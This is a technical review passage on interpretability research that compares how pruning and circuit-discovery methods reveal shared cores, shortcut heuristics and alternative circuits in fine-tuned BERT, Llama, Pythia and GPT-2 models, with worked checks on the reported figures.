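The timing of the rise is less certain. Testing one checkpoint at sparsity levels from 5% to 95% in steps of 5%, with three seeds each, takes 57 pruning runs, or about 85 GPU hours at the stated 90 minutes per run. Bhaskar and colleagues estimate that the whole study used 750 GPU hours, so they can have tested only a few checkpoints this thoroughly.

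### How the accuracy criterion affects the rise

The out-of-domain effective size starts low whether or not the model has a core, because early checkpoints score near zero on the HANS non-entailment examples and a subnetwork that always answers "entailment" matches that score. The effective size has to rise once the model gets some of these examples right, because a subnetwork that gives a constant answer no longer matches the model's score.

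GPT-2 is an example of this effect without any generalisation. Late in training, on HANS examples where the shortcut gives the right answer, its accuracy fell slightly and its effective size rose slightly. Bhaskar and colleagues suggest that the model's contradiction shortcuts are responsible, but the measure alone could produce the rise, because always answering "entailment" matches a model that gets all these examples right but not one that makes mistakes.

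The accuracy criterion could even reverse the grokking result, making the network seem to grow as it generalised. Merrill and colleagues required a subnetwork to give the same prediction as the full network on every input. Before grokking, a parity network gets about half of the unseen inputs right, and a few neurons performing at chance would match that accuracy. Under a 3-point accuracy rule, the network's effective size on unseen data could therefore be close to zero before grokking and six or eight neurons afterwards.

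Requiring identical predictions would not solve the problem for BERT's early checkpoints, because the model gives the same answer to nearly all of HANS and a subnetwork that always gives that answer would agree with it. The stricter rule would help later, when the model gets about a third of the "if" clauses right and a subnetwork could get the same score by getting a different third right.

The mixed data are a better test because a model that scores 83% on MNLI and 0% on HANS averages 41.5%, whereas always answering "entailment" would average about 17%. A faithful subnetwork must therefore do most of the MNLI task from the start, and the later rise reflects the extra components needed to do well on HANS too. However, this adds little to the finding that sparse subnetworks of the finished model generalise poorly.

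The later estimates of effective size may also be too high. The search selects subnetworks only for how well they match the model on in-domain data, so it could miss a small one that generalises. Effective size is also defined as the size of the smallest faithful subnetwork, but the estimate uses average accuracy over three seeds, so one successful seed is not enough to lower it. Averaging makes little difference while every subnetwork scores near zero, but it matters more in the finished model, where subnetworks of the same size differ by up to 46 points on one type of example.

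The in-domain curve allows a fairer comparison with grokking. A parity network needs many neurons to reproduce memorised training answers but only six or eight once it has learned the rule, so its effective size on training data should shrink by either criterion. BERT's in-domain size stays flat, which is evidence against a switch to a more compact solution.

A flat curve is weaker evidence for a core. A larger general solution could come to determine the full model's output while the old shortcut stays intact. Pruning could then still find the shortcut, which would match the full model in-domain, and the curve would stay flat. This is realistic because weight decay in fine-tuning is too weak to remove a solution the model no longer uses.

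### The nine heads before generalisation

Bhaskar and colleagues also checked which heads the subnetworks contained at the checkpoint just before the MNLI model started to generalise. These subnetworks already contained the nine heads common to all the final subnetworks. This is stronger evidence for a shared core than the rise in effective size, because it shows that the heads kept by the early subnetworks remain in the later ones that partly generalise.

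The rise in effective size shows when HANS accuracy starts to depend on more components, but not when the additional heads appear, and nobody has identified those heads. A head that tracks grammatical structure could have been doing so since pretraining, with fine-tuning only training later layers to use its output. The additional heads would then have appeared as early as the core.

### Whether the common heads predate fine-tuning

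The core could also come from pretraining. The first checkpoint was saved after training on 16,000 examples, and BERT cannot be pruned for MNLI in the same way before fine-tuning. Its classifier starts with random weights, so there is no task behaviour for a subnetwork to preserve.

There is indirect evidence from comparing the two tasks. The MNLI model has nine common heads and the QQP model has eight, and five are the same: heads 3 and 5 in layer 2, head 0 in layer 4, head 11 in layer 8 and head 9 in layer 9. Two random sets of these sizes would share

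- 8 × 9 / 144 = 0.5 heads

on average, and would share five or more about once in 70,000 draws. The result is not just a preference for certain layers. If each set kept its own number of heads per layer but the heads were otherwise random, the expected overlap would still be only 0.9.

Head numbers are arbitrary, so two copies of BERT that started from different random weights could both learn to match repeated words but use differently numbered heads to do it. The MNLI and QQP models started from the same pretrained weights, which is the most likely reason that the same heads became important in both.

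Bhaskar and colleagues suggest that these heads may already detect word overlap before fine-tuning, but leave the question to future work. Alternatively, pretraining might only have made them the easiest heads to train to match words. Both tasks reward comparing two sentences, so fine-tuning on either task could have pushed the same heads in the same direction. Looking at where the five heads attend in the original BERT would help distinguish these explanations.

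Another test could use grafting, a method from Panigrahi, Saunshi and colleagues (2023), in *Task-Specific Skill Localization in Fine-tuned Language Models*. It combines the weights of a model from before and after fine-tuning:

- grafted weights = γ · fine-tuned weights + (1 − γ) · pretrained weights

Each weight has a γ of 1 if it takes its fine-tuned value and 0 if it keeps its pretrained one. The aim is to find the smallest set of fine-tuned weights that preserves task performance. Bhaskar and colleagues report that about 0.01% of the weights recover most of the gains from fine-tuning. In BERT-base, that would be about 11,000 weights, or 6% of the number in a single head.

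Such a small change can only be enough if the pretrained model already computes most of what the task requires. But the selected weights could be spread over many heads, so the figure does not show that any particular head stayed the same. A researcher could test this for BERT's core by returning the nine common heads to their pretrained weights and leaving everything else fine-tuned. If accuracy on MNLI and HANS barely changed, fine-tuning would not have been necessary to build those heads.

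### Fine-tuning when the model already has a useful ability

Studies of other models show that existing circuits can survive fine-tuning. Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, studied entity tracking in Llama-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters. Each prompt put objects in seven labelled boxes ("The apple is in Box F") and ended with a question such as "Box F contains the". Using path patching, they found 72 heads that could do the task as well as the whole model. They then ran the same 72 heads in three fine-tuned versions of Llama, with these accuracies:

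| Model | Fine-tuning data | Full model | Same 72 heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | None | 66% | 66% |
| Vicuna-7B | User conversations | 67% | 65% |
| Goat-7B | Arithmetic | 82% | 73% |
| FLoat-7B | Arithmetic | 82% | 72% |

Random sets of 72 heads scored 1% or less. FLoat's training adjusted all the weights, whereas Goat's used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them. In both models, the 72 heads did better than the whole original Llama but scored about 10 points lower than the full fine-tuned model, so other components must also contribute.

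When Prakash and colleagues searched Goat and FLoat separately, they found circuits of 175 heads that roughly contained the original 72. According to their published lists, 54 of the 72 heads (75%) have the same role in Goat's circuit, six have a different role, and 12 are missing. This overlap is far more than chance would produce.

The growth from 72 to 175 heads is also partly a result of how Prakash and colleagues searched. Path patching ranks heads but does not determine how many to keep, so they started with the top 90 for Llama and the top 200 for Goat, then removed those that contributed little. The accuracy gap in the table is better evidence that the arithmetic models use additional heads.

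They also copied activations from the fine-tuned models into Llama while it processed the same prompt. Replacing only the outputs of the heads that retrieve the object's name was enough to raise Llama to the fine-tuned models' accuracy. Fine-tuning had therefore improved a step that Llama already performed. This resembles a core with additions, but Llama could track entities before fine-tuning, and none of the fine-tuning data was designed to teach that skill. BERT, by contrast, has to learn to use its heads for a new classification task.

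Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, studied something closer to a shortcut. They pretrained small transformers to count how often a letter, usually "a", occurs in artificial strings. They then fine-tuned the models to count "b", using strings in which "b" often occurred exactly once more than "a". A model could get the right answer on these strings by counting "a" and adding one.

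When only 0.1% of the counting examples in pretraining involved "b", the fine-tuned models did well only on strings where this shortcut worked. Removing 5 to 15 neurons restored their ability to count "a" and lowered their accuracy on the new task. Jain and colleagues call this small addition to an existing ability a wrapper. When "b" was more common in pretraining, the models learned to count it properly, as long as some of the fine-tuning strings did not follow the pattern.

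This suggests that whether fine-tuning produces a shortcut depends partly on what the model learned in pretraining. It could help explain why RoBERTa, which had more extensive pretraining than BERT, generalises better on HANS. It also shows that a small change late in training can make a model's behaviour look like a new solution while most of the earlier computation continues.

The evidence for wrappers was clearest when the learning rate in fine-tuning was a hundredth of the rate in pretraining. At a tenth of the pretraining rate, fine-tuning could damage the original ability if it was only useful for the shortcut. Jain and colleagues also took models that wrote simple English stories and trained them to stop including plot twists. After 30 steps of further training to bring the twists back, these models included them in 44% to 88% of stories. A model that had never seen twists in pretraining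 reached 31%.

### Fine-tuning when the model has to learn the task

Circuits seem to change more when the model starts out bad at the task. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, fine-tuned Pythia-1.4B on five kinds of mathematical problem. On addition and subtraction with numbers up to 300, for example, training all the weights raised its accuracy from 18% to 79%. They used EAP-IG to find a circuit at each of several checkpoints, keeping the top 5% of edges.

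The new nodes (heads and MLP layers) were mostly in the middle and later layers, while the edges changed most in the middle layers. The early layers barely changed. This pattern would fit a BERT in which fine-tuning preserves the word-matching heads in layers 2 to 4 and trains later layers to use them. But BERT's core is not simply a set of early layers that fine-tuning left unchanged, because four of its nine common heads are in layers 8 to 10.

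Wang and colleagues also found that edges changed two to three times as much as nodes, relative to their numbers in the original circuit. They contrast this with the results of Prakash and colleagues, whose fine-tuned models mainly added heads. Part of the difference between edges and nodes comes from how they are counted. A node stays in the circuit as long as any of its edges does, so many of its edges can change before it drops out.

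Still, the BERT study could not detect this kind of rewiring, because a mask over whole heads shows that the same nine heads remain, but not whether they still read from and write to the same places. BERT could keep its core and learn to generalise mainly by changing the connections between heads it already uses.

Wang and colleagues have some evidence that the changes they found are important for learning. They gave larger LoRA matrices to the five layers whose edges had changed most and fine-tuned the original model again. Accuracy on addition and subtraction up to 300 reached 82.7%, compared with 77.5% when they chose the five layers at random.

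Chen, Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Beyond Static Interpretability*, report even larger changes. They scored individual weight matrices within the heads and MLP layers of Mistral-7B, another language model, before and after fine-tuning on four simple language tasks. These are finer units than whole heads or MLP layers. Only 18% to 24% of the 50 highest-scoring matrices after fine-tuning had been in the top 50 before, though this is still more than the less than 3% expected by chance, since the model has more than 2,000 such matrices.

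They then tried to predict the later scores without fully fine-tuning the model. A brief trial run, using 1% of the data and 1% of the usual learning rate, gave the direction in which the weights were starting to move. They extrapolated along that direction:

- later score ≈ current score + ½ · [S(θ) + S(θ + K·Δθ)] · K·Δθ

θ is the current weights, Δθ is the change in the trial run, and K is how far to extrapolate. S is the gradient of the score with respect to the weights, so it measures how quickly a part's importance changes as the weights change. Averaging over ten values of K, this method raised the overlap with the true top 50 to between 28% and 36%.

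The low overlap may not mean that fine-tuning builds a new mechanism. In Chen and colleagues' estimates of the later scores, the top ten parts account for nearly 90% of the total effect, so the other 40 entries on the list could change with little consequence. They don't report how much the list differs between separate fine-tuning runs, so it's unclear how much of the change is noise.

Overlap was also a poor guide to which parts were worth training. Scores taken straight after the trial run overlapped with the final top 50 by only 18% to 22%, no more than the original scores did. But on a separate set of arithmetic tasks, using the post-trial scores to place larger LoRA matrices gave 99.6% accuracy, compared with 83.5% for the original scores and 76.4% for random placement.

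## Sparse subnetworks that generalise better, and what pruning can show

Bhaskar and colleagues found no subnetwork sparser than 30% that generalised as well as the full BERT model. Two years earlier, Liu and colleagues had removed up to 70% of BERT's weights and found subnetworks that generalised better than the full model. Both results can be right, because the two groups removed different things and trained their masks for different goals. But the earlier result raises a problem for all research of this kind, because a search for subnetworks might create a solution that the model never had.

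### Masks over single weights

Liu and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-base on MNLI for three epochs, froze it, and learned a separate mask for each of the roughly 84 million weights in its transformer layers. In the simplest version, they trained the masks on the MNLI labels with the same loss as ordinary fine-tuning. At up to 70% sparsity, the subnetworks kept about 95% or more of the full model's in-domain performance and slightly outperformed it on HANS and PAWS. The researchers suggest that pruning may have removed some weights related to the shortcut.

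They got a larger improvement with a debiasing loss called product of experts. It uses a second, deliberately weak model that sees only word-overlap features, such as whether every word of the hypothesis occurs in the premise. If p_b is the weak model's set of label probabilities and p_m is the subnetwork's, then

- p = softmax(log p_m + log p_b)
- loss = −log p(correct label)

The first line multiplies the two models' probabilities for each label and rescales the products to sum to one. Suppose the weak model gives "entailment" 80% and the other two labels 10% each, while the subnetwork gives all three labels equal probability. The combined probabilities are then 80%, 10% and 10%. If "entailment" is correct, the loss is only 0.22, so the subnetwork gains little by learning the shortcut. If "neutral" is correct, the loss is 2.30, and the subnetwork can lower it only by learning something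 the weak model misses. At test time, the subnetwork makes predictions without the weak model.

Liu and colleagues also tried this loss on RoBERTa-base and on BERT-large, which has 340 million parameters. The subnetworks in this table come from the ordinarily fine-tuned models (accuracy in percent):

| Model | MNLI | HANS |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-base, ordinary fine-tuning | 87.1 | 68.3 |
| RoBERTa-base, fine-tuned with product of experts | 86.6 | 76.2 |
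| RoBERTa-base, 50% sparse subnetwork | 85.4 | 75.2 |
| BERT-large, ordinary fine-tuning | 86.8 | 69.4 |
| BERT-large, fine-tuned with product of experts | 86.3 | 76.3 |
| BERT-large, 50% sparse subnetwork | 85.5 | 75.4 |

Choosing which weights to keep improved HANS accuracy almost as much as retraining every weight with the same loss. These scores cover both the entailment and non-entailment halves of HANS, so a model that scores 75% overall and gets every entailment example right is wrong on half of the non-entailment examples.

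The gains disappeared in sparser subnetworks. At 70% sparsity, the BERT-large subnetworks averaged 60.2% on HANS, partly because mask training failed for some random seeds. Raising the sparsity gradually from 50% to 70% brought the average back up to 70.2%. At 90% sparsity, BERT-base subnetworks scored 72.1% on MNLI and 52.6% on HANS. Like Bhaskar and colleagues' 70% sparse subnetworks, they mostly relied on the shortcut.

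Liu and colleagues also added HANS's 30,000 training examples to the data used to find the masks. Subnetworks of fine-tuned BERT at 20% to 70% sparsity then reached nearly 100% accuracy on the HANS test examples, with in-domain accuracy close to the full model's. On PAWS and a fact-checking task, the same approach only narrowed the gap between in-domain and out-of-domain performance.

Liu and colleagues call these subnetworks "almost unbiased", which is true of the sentence types in HANS but may not hold more widely. BERT learns those types easily from examples, but in McCoy and colleagues' experiment what it learned did not generalise to passive sentences withheld from training.

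### Why head-level pruning gave a different result

Liu and colleagues prune individual weights, while Bhaskar and colleagues prune whole components. A weight-level mask can remove half of BERT's weights and leave all 144 heads partly working. Liu and colleagues also required every weight matrix to have the same sparsity, so their search could not delete a whole MLP layer. One of their 70% sparse subnetworks could contain all of the common heads and every additional head that generalisation needs, each with fewer weights. The 30% limit that Bhaskar and colleagues found applies to how many whole components BERT can lose.

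In RoBERTa-base, the unit of pruning may make a large difference. Bhaskar and colleagues' 50% sparse head-level subnetworks averaged 67.4% on subject-object swaps, compared with 99.4% for their full model, whereas Liu and colleagues' 50% sparse subnetworks beat their full model on HANS by nearly 7 points. The two studies also used different loss functions and scoring, so the unit may explain only part of the difference in results.

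Another difference is that Bhaskar and colleagues trained their masks to reproduce the full model's predictions, including its mistakes, while Liu and colleagues trained theirs on the correct labels. Training on labels rewards a mask for getting MNLI's few counterexamples to the overlap rule right, even where the full model gets them wrong. Liu and colleagues also stopped fine-tuning BERT after three epochs, well before its accuracy on HANS stops rising, and mask training then added five more epochs on the labelled data. The slight gain from ordinary mask training could therefore come from further learning rather than from removing a shortcut. Comparing these subnetworks with a BERT fine-tuned for eight epochs would help separate the two explanations.

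The methods also differ in how much information about the shortcut they use. Bhaskar and colleagues' search used none. Product of experts needs no HANS examples, but someone must identify the shortcut and describe it in a list of features. Finding the near-perfect subnetworks required HANS examples. Those subnetworks show that a generalising subnetwork exists and can be found when the search is given information about the shortcut, whereas Bhaskar and colleagues tested which parts survive when the search uses only in-domain data.

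The choice of checkpoint probably matters less, since both groups used late ones. Bhaskar and colleagues always kept the last checkpoint. Liu and colleagues noticed that at low sparsity, in-domain accuracy peaked early in mask training, when the subnetworks did not yet generalise well, so they picked the checkpoint with the best in-domain accuracy from the last 30% of training. Out-of-domain results therefore influenced the rule, although they were not used to select the checkpoint in a given run.

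### Whether a mask can learn a solution

Removing weights changes what a network does, so choosing which weights to remove is a way of training it. In *Masking as an Efficient Alternative to Finetuning for Pretrained Language Models*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2020) took pretrained BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT (a smaller version of BERT) and learned a mask, which selects the weights to remove, for each of eleven tasks. They didn't adjust any weights. The new classifier on top also kept its random weights and had its own mask. Performance was comparable to fine-tuning. BERT generally did well when mask training began with 3% to 10% of the weights removed, and badly when it began with 95% removed.

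Liu and colleagues also found that, on their tasks, masks over pretrained BERT were competitive with an ordinary fine-tuned model at up to 50% sparsity. When the masks were also trained on HANS examples, the resulting subnetworks of pretrained BERT reached very high accuracy on HANS, but did worse in-domain than subnetworks of fine-tuned BERT.

Liu and colleagues conclude that pretrained BERT already contains robust subnetworks for these tasks. A near-perfect subnetwork in the fine-tuned model is therefore weak evidence that fine-tuning built an unbiased solution, since masks can also get very high HANS accuracy from a BERT that has never been trained on MNLI. Fine-tuning did add something, though. When masks were trained on in-domain data alone, those over pretrained BERT learned more slowly and ended with lower accuracy than those over fine-tuned BERT, especially on HANS. Starting from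 a BERT about 55% of the way through fine-tuning worked nearly as well as starting from the finished model.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023) prove in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* that, with high probability, a transformer with random weights can be pruned one weight at a time until it closely approximates a given smaller transformer. The result holds for any smaller transformer with L layers whose weight matrices are not too large, when the random transformer is wider and has 4L layers.

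The proof uses the fact that adding up a well-chosen subset of many random numbers can produce almost any value. Twenty random numbers between −1 and 1 have about a million subsets, so the sum of some subset will almost certainly be very close to 0.37, for example. Similarly, if a network has many random paths between two points, keeping the right ones can imitate a single connection of any strength. Two pruned layers imitate each original layer in this way, and the remaining layers pass their input on almost unchanged.

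Bhaskar and colleagues cite this work as a reason not to prune single weights. The theorem is also relevant to overlap because it implies that two pruned versions of the random network can keep exactly the same weights in any given weight matrix and still behave completely differently.

The theorem proves that such a pruned network exists, but not that gradient descent would find it. It also requires the random network to be much larger than the one it imitates. A 12-layer network like BERT could imitate only a narrower transformer with at most three layers.

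In practice, frozen weights do limit what a mask can learn. Cao and colleagues compared masks with fine-tuning on several linguistic tasks, including dependency parsing, which means finding the grammatical relations between words. They used pretrained BERT and two versions in which they had replaced some or all of the weights with random ones:

| Dependency parsing score | Masks | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
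| Pretrained BERT | 86.9 | 89.9 |
| Random layers, pretrained word vectors | 54.3 | 79.1 |
| Everything random | 39.8 | 74.5 |

Masks nearly matched fine-tuning on the pretrained model but fell far behind on random weights, so most of their success must depend on what BERT learned in pretraining. However, these masks switched weights on or off in groups of 768. Liu and colleagues' masks switched each weight separately, which allows many more possible subnetworks.

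The number of yes-or-no choices in a mask sets a rough upper limit on what it can learn. The correct labels for all 392,702 MNLI training pairs take about 620,000 bits to store. A mask over 84 million weights could in principle store more than 100 times that much, but a mask over BERT's 156 components couldn't store the labels of even 100 examples. A head-level mask therefore can't memorise the task, though it can still select an unusual combination of heads.

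A direct check, described in *Break It Down* (Lepori, Serre and Pavlick, 2023), is to run the same mask training on a randomly initialised network. If the results are the same, the subnetwork's behaviour isn't evidence of anything the trained model learned. Liu and colleagues report no such control for HANS.

Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues (2024) report a result in *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees* that works like a control for head-level masks. They trained small transformers from scratch to turn statements into questions, using examples that each fitted two rules. One rule moves the first auxiliary verb to the front, and the other moves the main clause's auxiliary. For "My walrus who doesn't sing does move", the first rule produces the ungrammatical "Doesn't my walrus who sing does move?" and the second produces "Does my walrus who doesn't sing move?".

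Ahuja and colleagues learned masks over attention heads, using a little data that distinguished the rules, and found separate subnetworks for the two rules in the same model. Both persisted throughout training, even though the full model behaved more like one of them. But when the training data included examples that only the correct rule could explain, some of these subnetworks disappeared. If the masks could create either rule from any set of heads, changing the model's training data should not have removed any subnetworks. This is good evidence that head-level masks mostly find subnetworks the model already contains, at least in small models. The results also support the idea that a model can hold rival solutions, though two such subnetworks could still share heads.

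A subnetwork found by masking can also get the right answers for the wrong reasons. Kumon and Yanaka (2025), in *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization*, trained a small transformer to translate English into Japanese. In its training data, phrases like "on the table" described only direct objects, and the model was then tested on them in other positions. When such phrases described indirect objects, as in "The friend gave the girl in the room a hat", the full model translated 47.0% of sentences exactly right. Masks over individual weights, trained on examples of the new pattern, raised this to 91.4%.

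Kumon and Yanaka then erased from the subnetwork's internal vectors the information about which phrases modified indirect objects. If the subnetwork had relied only on the grammatical rule, its accuracy should have dropped to zero, but much of it remained. They conclude that the subnetwork was partly using a method that did not depend on the grammar.

In the same study, training weight-level masks did not work well on every task. When the phrases described subjects and the model had to produce a logical formula instead of a translation, mask training raised accuracy only from 0.1% to 12.4%.

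### Generalisation lost through simplification

Pruning can also make a model look worse at generalising than it is. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) trained two-layer transformers to predict closing brackets in strings with 20 types of bracket. These models handled new arrangements of brackets almost perfectly. The researchers then compressed the vectors that determine the second layer's attention pattern, using as few as four dimensions. The compressed model made nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar arrangements, but the two often disagreed on new ones, where the compressed model did worse.

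Making the second layer put all its attention on the highest-scoring token had the opposite effect. The simplified model did slightly better than the original on brackets nested more deeply than any in training. A simplified model that generalises better can therefore be just as misleading about the original as one that generalises worse.

One likely reason for the failures is that simplification keeps whatever a model represents most strongly. Lampinen and colleagues (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained a network to compute an easy feature and a hard one. Keeping only the two strongest directions in its internal vectors was enough for the network to identify the easy feature perfectly, but accuracy on the hard feature stayed at chance until they kept at least four.

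Something similar could happen when researchers prune BERT on MNLI, where word overlap helps on most examples and sentence structure matters on relatively few. Heads that handle structure would then be among the first removed, however important they are in the full model. Bhaskar and colleagues describe their result as another case of the gap that Friedman and colleagues found. This means that the 70% sparse subnetworks fail on HANS partly because of how the search chose them. The experiments that removed one head at a time from the full model are less prone to this problem because they left nearly everything else in place.

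### What each kind of pruning supports

Pruning heads to match the full model's predictions is a good way to find which components its in-domain behaviour consistently relies on. It supports the claim that a common set of heads exists, but it can't rule out a small subnetwork that generalises, because the pruning objective doesn't favour one.

Weight-level masks trained with in-domain data and a debiasing loss support a different claim, that the fine-tuned weights that remain after pruning are enough for better generalisation. They don't show that the full model was already running that better solution alongside the shortcut. Masks trained on HANS examples are even weaker evidence about the original model, because the masks may have learned part of the solution from those examples.

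None of this contradicts the shared-core account, which allows a sparse subnetwork to generalise as long as it keeps the core. In *Debiasing Masks*, Meissner, Sugawara and Aizawa (2022) learned masks for fine-tuned models that matched or beat standard debiasing methods, which doesn't contradict the account either. They assume a certain subset of weights causes the bias. That could be true even if the shortcut and the general solution use the same heads, since a mask can remove some of a head's weights and keep the ones that match words.

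A subnetwork that generalised well without the common heads would be much stronger evidence against a shared core. Liu and colleagues don't report which heads their subnetworks rely on, and Bhaskar and colleagues don't compare their common heads with those subnetworks, so it appears that no one has measured how far the two overlap. The overlap can't be worked out from the published results either, because the head numbers in the two studies don't correspond. Liu and colleagues used the version of BERT that ignores capital letters, and Bhaskar and colleagues used the one that doesn't.

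Testing whether the unbiased subnetwork builds on the same core would require running both kinds of pruning on the same fine-tuned model, then removing the common heads from the unbiased subnetwork one at a time. If HANS accuracy fell sharply while in-domain accuracy held, as it did for several of these heads in the full BERT model, the unbiased subnetwork would be building on that core. This would be a better test than counting the surviving weights in each common head, because a head that keeps half of its weights might do something new.

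## Nearly disjoint circuits for a single task

Bhaskar and colleagues found nine attention heads in all 24 subnetworks of their MNLI model. But their search had no penalty for selecting the same heads each time, so other subnetworks might do the task without those nine. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen and colleagues added a penalty for reusing parts of earlier circuits. In GPT-2 Small, without any fine-tuning, they found two circuits that do the same task perfectly and share only 4.1% of their edges.

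### A penalty on reusing edges

The main task is indirect object identification (IOI), the two-names task from earlier circuit studies. After a prompt such as "Then, Brian and Justin had a long argument. Afterwards Brian said to", GPT-2 should continue with "Justin". An answer counts as correct if the model gives "Justin" a higher probability than "Brian", so guessing scores 50%. Chen and colleagues kept only prompts that the full model answers correctly.

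They built the penalty into DiscoGP, which sets cut edges to zero. Each edge e has a learnable number lₑ, and σ(lₑ) measures how likely the edge is to stay. Once one run has found a set of edges R, the next run adds a penalty:

- overlap = (1/|E|) · Σ σ(lₑ), summed over the edges in R

where |E| is the number of edges in the model. The full loss is

- fidelity + λₛ · sparsity + λ_c · completeness + λₒ · overlap

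The first three terms come from DiscoGP. The sparsity term is the same sum as the overlap term, but over all edges, and the completeness term rewards poor performance by the circuit's complement (the edges it leaves out). Keeping a new edge adds a penalty of λₛ, while keeping one from an earlier circuit adds λₛ + λₒ, so the search should reuse an edge only if it is hard to replace.

The two IOI circuits, A and B, have 1,158 and 1,289 of GPT-2's roughly 32,500 edges. They share 96, which gives an IoU of 4.1%. On the other benchmarks, which test grammatical agreement and Python documentation, the circuit pairs have IoUs of 5.1% to 11.0% and accuracies above 91%.

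Chen and colleagues describe these overlaps as close to chance. But two random sets of the IOI circuits' sizes would share

- 1,158 × 1,289 / 32,500 ≈ 46 edges

on average, for an IoU of 1.9%. The actual overlap is about twice that, and more than seven standard deviations above it. It is also unusually low for this method. In a longer series of runs with the penalty, the first two circuits shared 213 edges (12.9%). Without the penalty, two runs with different seeds shared 292 (18.5%).

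The circuits from the longer series of 20 runs averaged 929 edges and 99.6% accuracy. Only 11 edges appeared in every circuit, compared with 20 in a series without the penalty. Chen and colleagues read the shrinking intersection as evidence against a common core. However, an edge drops out of the intersection if even one circuit lacks it, so a small intersection is compatible with a larger set of edges that most circuits need. Twenty random circuits of this size would almost never share even one edge. The 11 shared edges also survived a penalty designed to remove them, which suggests that they are hard to replace.

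### A core of three edges

Those 11 edges alone score over 90% on IOI. Chen and colleagues tested smaller and smaller subsets of them and found a three-edge circuit that scores 86.7%. It is a single path from the input to the first MLP layer, then to head 7 in layer 10, then to the output.

This circuit probably uses a very simple rule, favouring the name that occurs less often. In these experiments, each head has separate query and key inputs, which determine where it attends, and a value input, which determines what it copies. The three-edge path reaches only the value input. Because the query and key inputs are zero, where the head attends cannot depend on the words in the prompt, but its output can still depend on how often each name occurs. The right answer in IOI is always the name that occurs once. In the example, "Brian" occurs twice and "Justin" once, so if the head lowers a name's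 score each time that name occurs, it will favour "Justin".

Chen and colleagues do not test this explanation. If it is right, the three-edge circuit follows a heuristic much like word overlap in MNLI. They also do not test their circuits on prompts where counting names gives the wrong answer, which would be similar to the test HANS provides for word overlap. Circuits A and B could therefore generalise very differently even though both score 100%.

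Next, they removed the three edges from the full model:

| Edges removed | IOI accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Any one of the three | 99.8–99.9% |
| Any two of the three | 31.3–31.6% |
| All three | 31.2% |

The model can still do the task after any one edge is removed, but removing any two makes it do worse than guessing. The path alone can't explain this pattern, because cutting one edge already breaks the path. The edges must also matter through other routes. The first edge, for example, feeds an MLP layer whose output nearly every later component can take as input.

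The three edges look much harder to do without as a set. Deleting them from the circuits found earlier lowered average accuracy to 52.3%. When Chen and colleagues excluded all three from the search, they found no circuit that scored above 80%.

They did find accurate circuits without the three edges after splitting the prompts into two groups by the order of the names. But the answer is always the second name in one group, which includes the prompt about Brian and Justin, and always the first name in the other. A circuit could score 100% on either group by always choosing the name in that position, without tracking who is speaking. These circuits therefore don't show that the model can do the whole task without the core.

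### Whether the two circuits are independent

Deleting A from GPT-2 leaves 1,193 of B's 1,289 edges, all except the 96 that A and B share, but the remaining network scores only 46.2%. Deleting B leaves 1,062 of A's 1,158 edges, and the remaining network scores 45.8%. If A and B were independent solutions, each should still work after the other is deleted. So either each circuit needs some of the shared edges, or the roughly 30,000 other remaining edges interfere with it.

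The three-edge result supports the first explanation. Every circuit in the series of 20 contains those three edges, so every complement lacks them, and removing them alone makes the full model fail. If A and B also contain them, their complements would fail for the same reason. The completeness term may encourage this overlap, because including a few edges that the whole model depends on is an easy way to make the complement fail.

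Chen and colleagues argue that GPT-2 has several circuits for the task that are all active in normal use, rather than one main circuit with backups. Their experiments show that each circuit is sufficient when everything else is set to zero, but not that the full model uses each one, or that either could work without the edges they share. Running B alone without the 96 shared edges would directly test whether it needs them.

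A and B share few edges but most of their nodes. A uses 67.7% of the graph's nodes and B uses 73.0%, with a node IoU of 64.2%. For the Python documentation task, the node IoU was 93.0% and the edge IoU was 11.0%. A and B mostly connect the same heads and MLP layers in different ways, which a mask over whole heads could not detect.

So nearly disjoint edges are compatible with BERT's nine common heads. But the node IoU of 64.2% in GPT-2 is weak evidence for a core of shared heads, because two random sets of nodes that large would have an IoU of about 54%.

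### Why many circuits can give the same answer

Chen and colleagues also give a mathematical reason to expect many circuits for one task. Suppose that each edge adds a fixed amount to the correct name's lead over the wrong one, and that four edges add 3, 1, 2 and 2. The first two edges produce a lead of 4, and so do the last two, though the pairs share no edges. The number of possible subsets grows much faster than the number of edges, so with enough edges, some subsets must give almost the same output.

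Their proof treats a circuit's output as a sum with one term per edge, then rounds each score to the nearest multiple of a small number δ. If a circuit keeps s edges and no edge changes any score by more than B, the number of possible rounded outputs is at most

- K = (⌈2sB/δ⌉ + 1)^D

where D is the number of test prompts times the number of scores per prompt. If there are more than K circuits with s edges, at least two must have the same rounded output, so their scores differ by at most δ. With enough additional circuits, some pair must also have a low overlap. Finally, if the correct answer leads by γ and pruning changes every score by less than γ/2, the model's answer stays the same.

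The proof depends on strong assumptions. It leaves out the model's normalisation layers and assumes that the effects of edges add up near the full model's normal state, although these circuits omit over 96% of the edges. The counting step shows only that two circuits agree with each other, and the proof separately assumes that they also agree with the full model.

The counting condition is also hard to meet. The proof counts one edge for each head and MLP layer, which gives 156 edges in GPT-2 Small and fewer than 2¹⁵⁶ circuits. K is at least 2^D, so with two scores per prompt the condition fails for any test set of 78 or more prompts. Similar circuits may still exist when the condition fails, so the argument is a plausible explanation of what the search found, but it doesn't establish that GPT-2 must have such circuits.

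Networks small enough to check completely provide more direct evidence. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They then tested every possible circuit. Many reproduced the network's answers perfectly, and a single circuit could have several valid interpretations as a series of logic gates. Because they checked all the circuits, a faulty search cannot explain the result. But two circuits can count as different while sharing most of their parts, so the result doesn't show that nearly disjoint circuits are common.

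### How the loss changes the overlap

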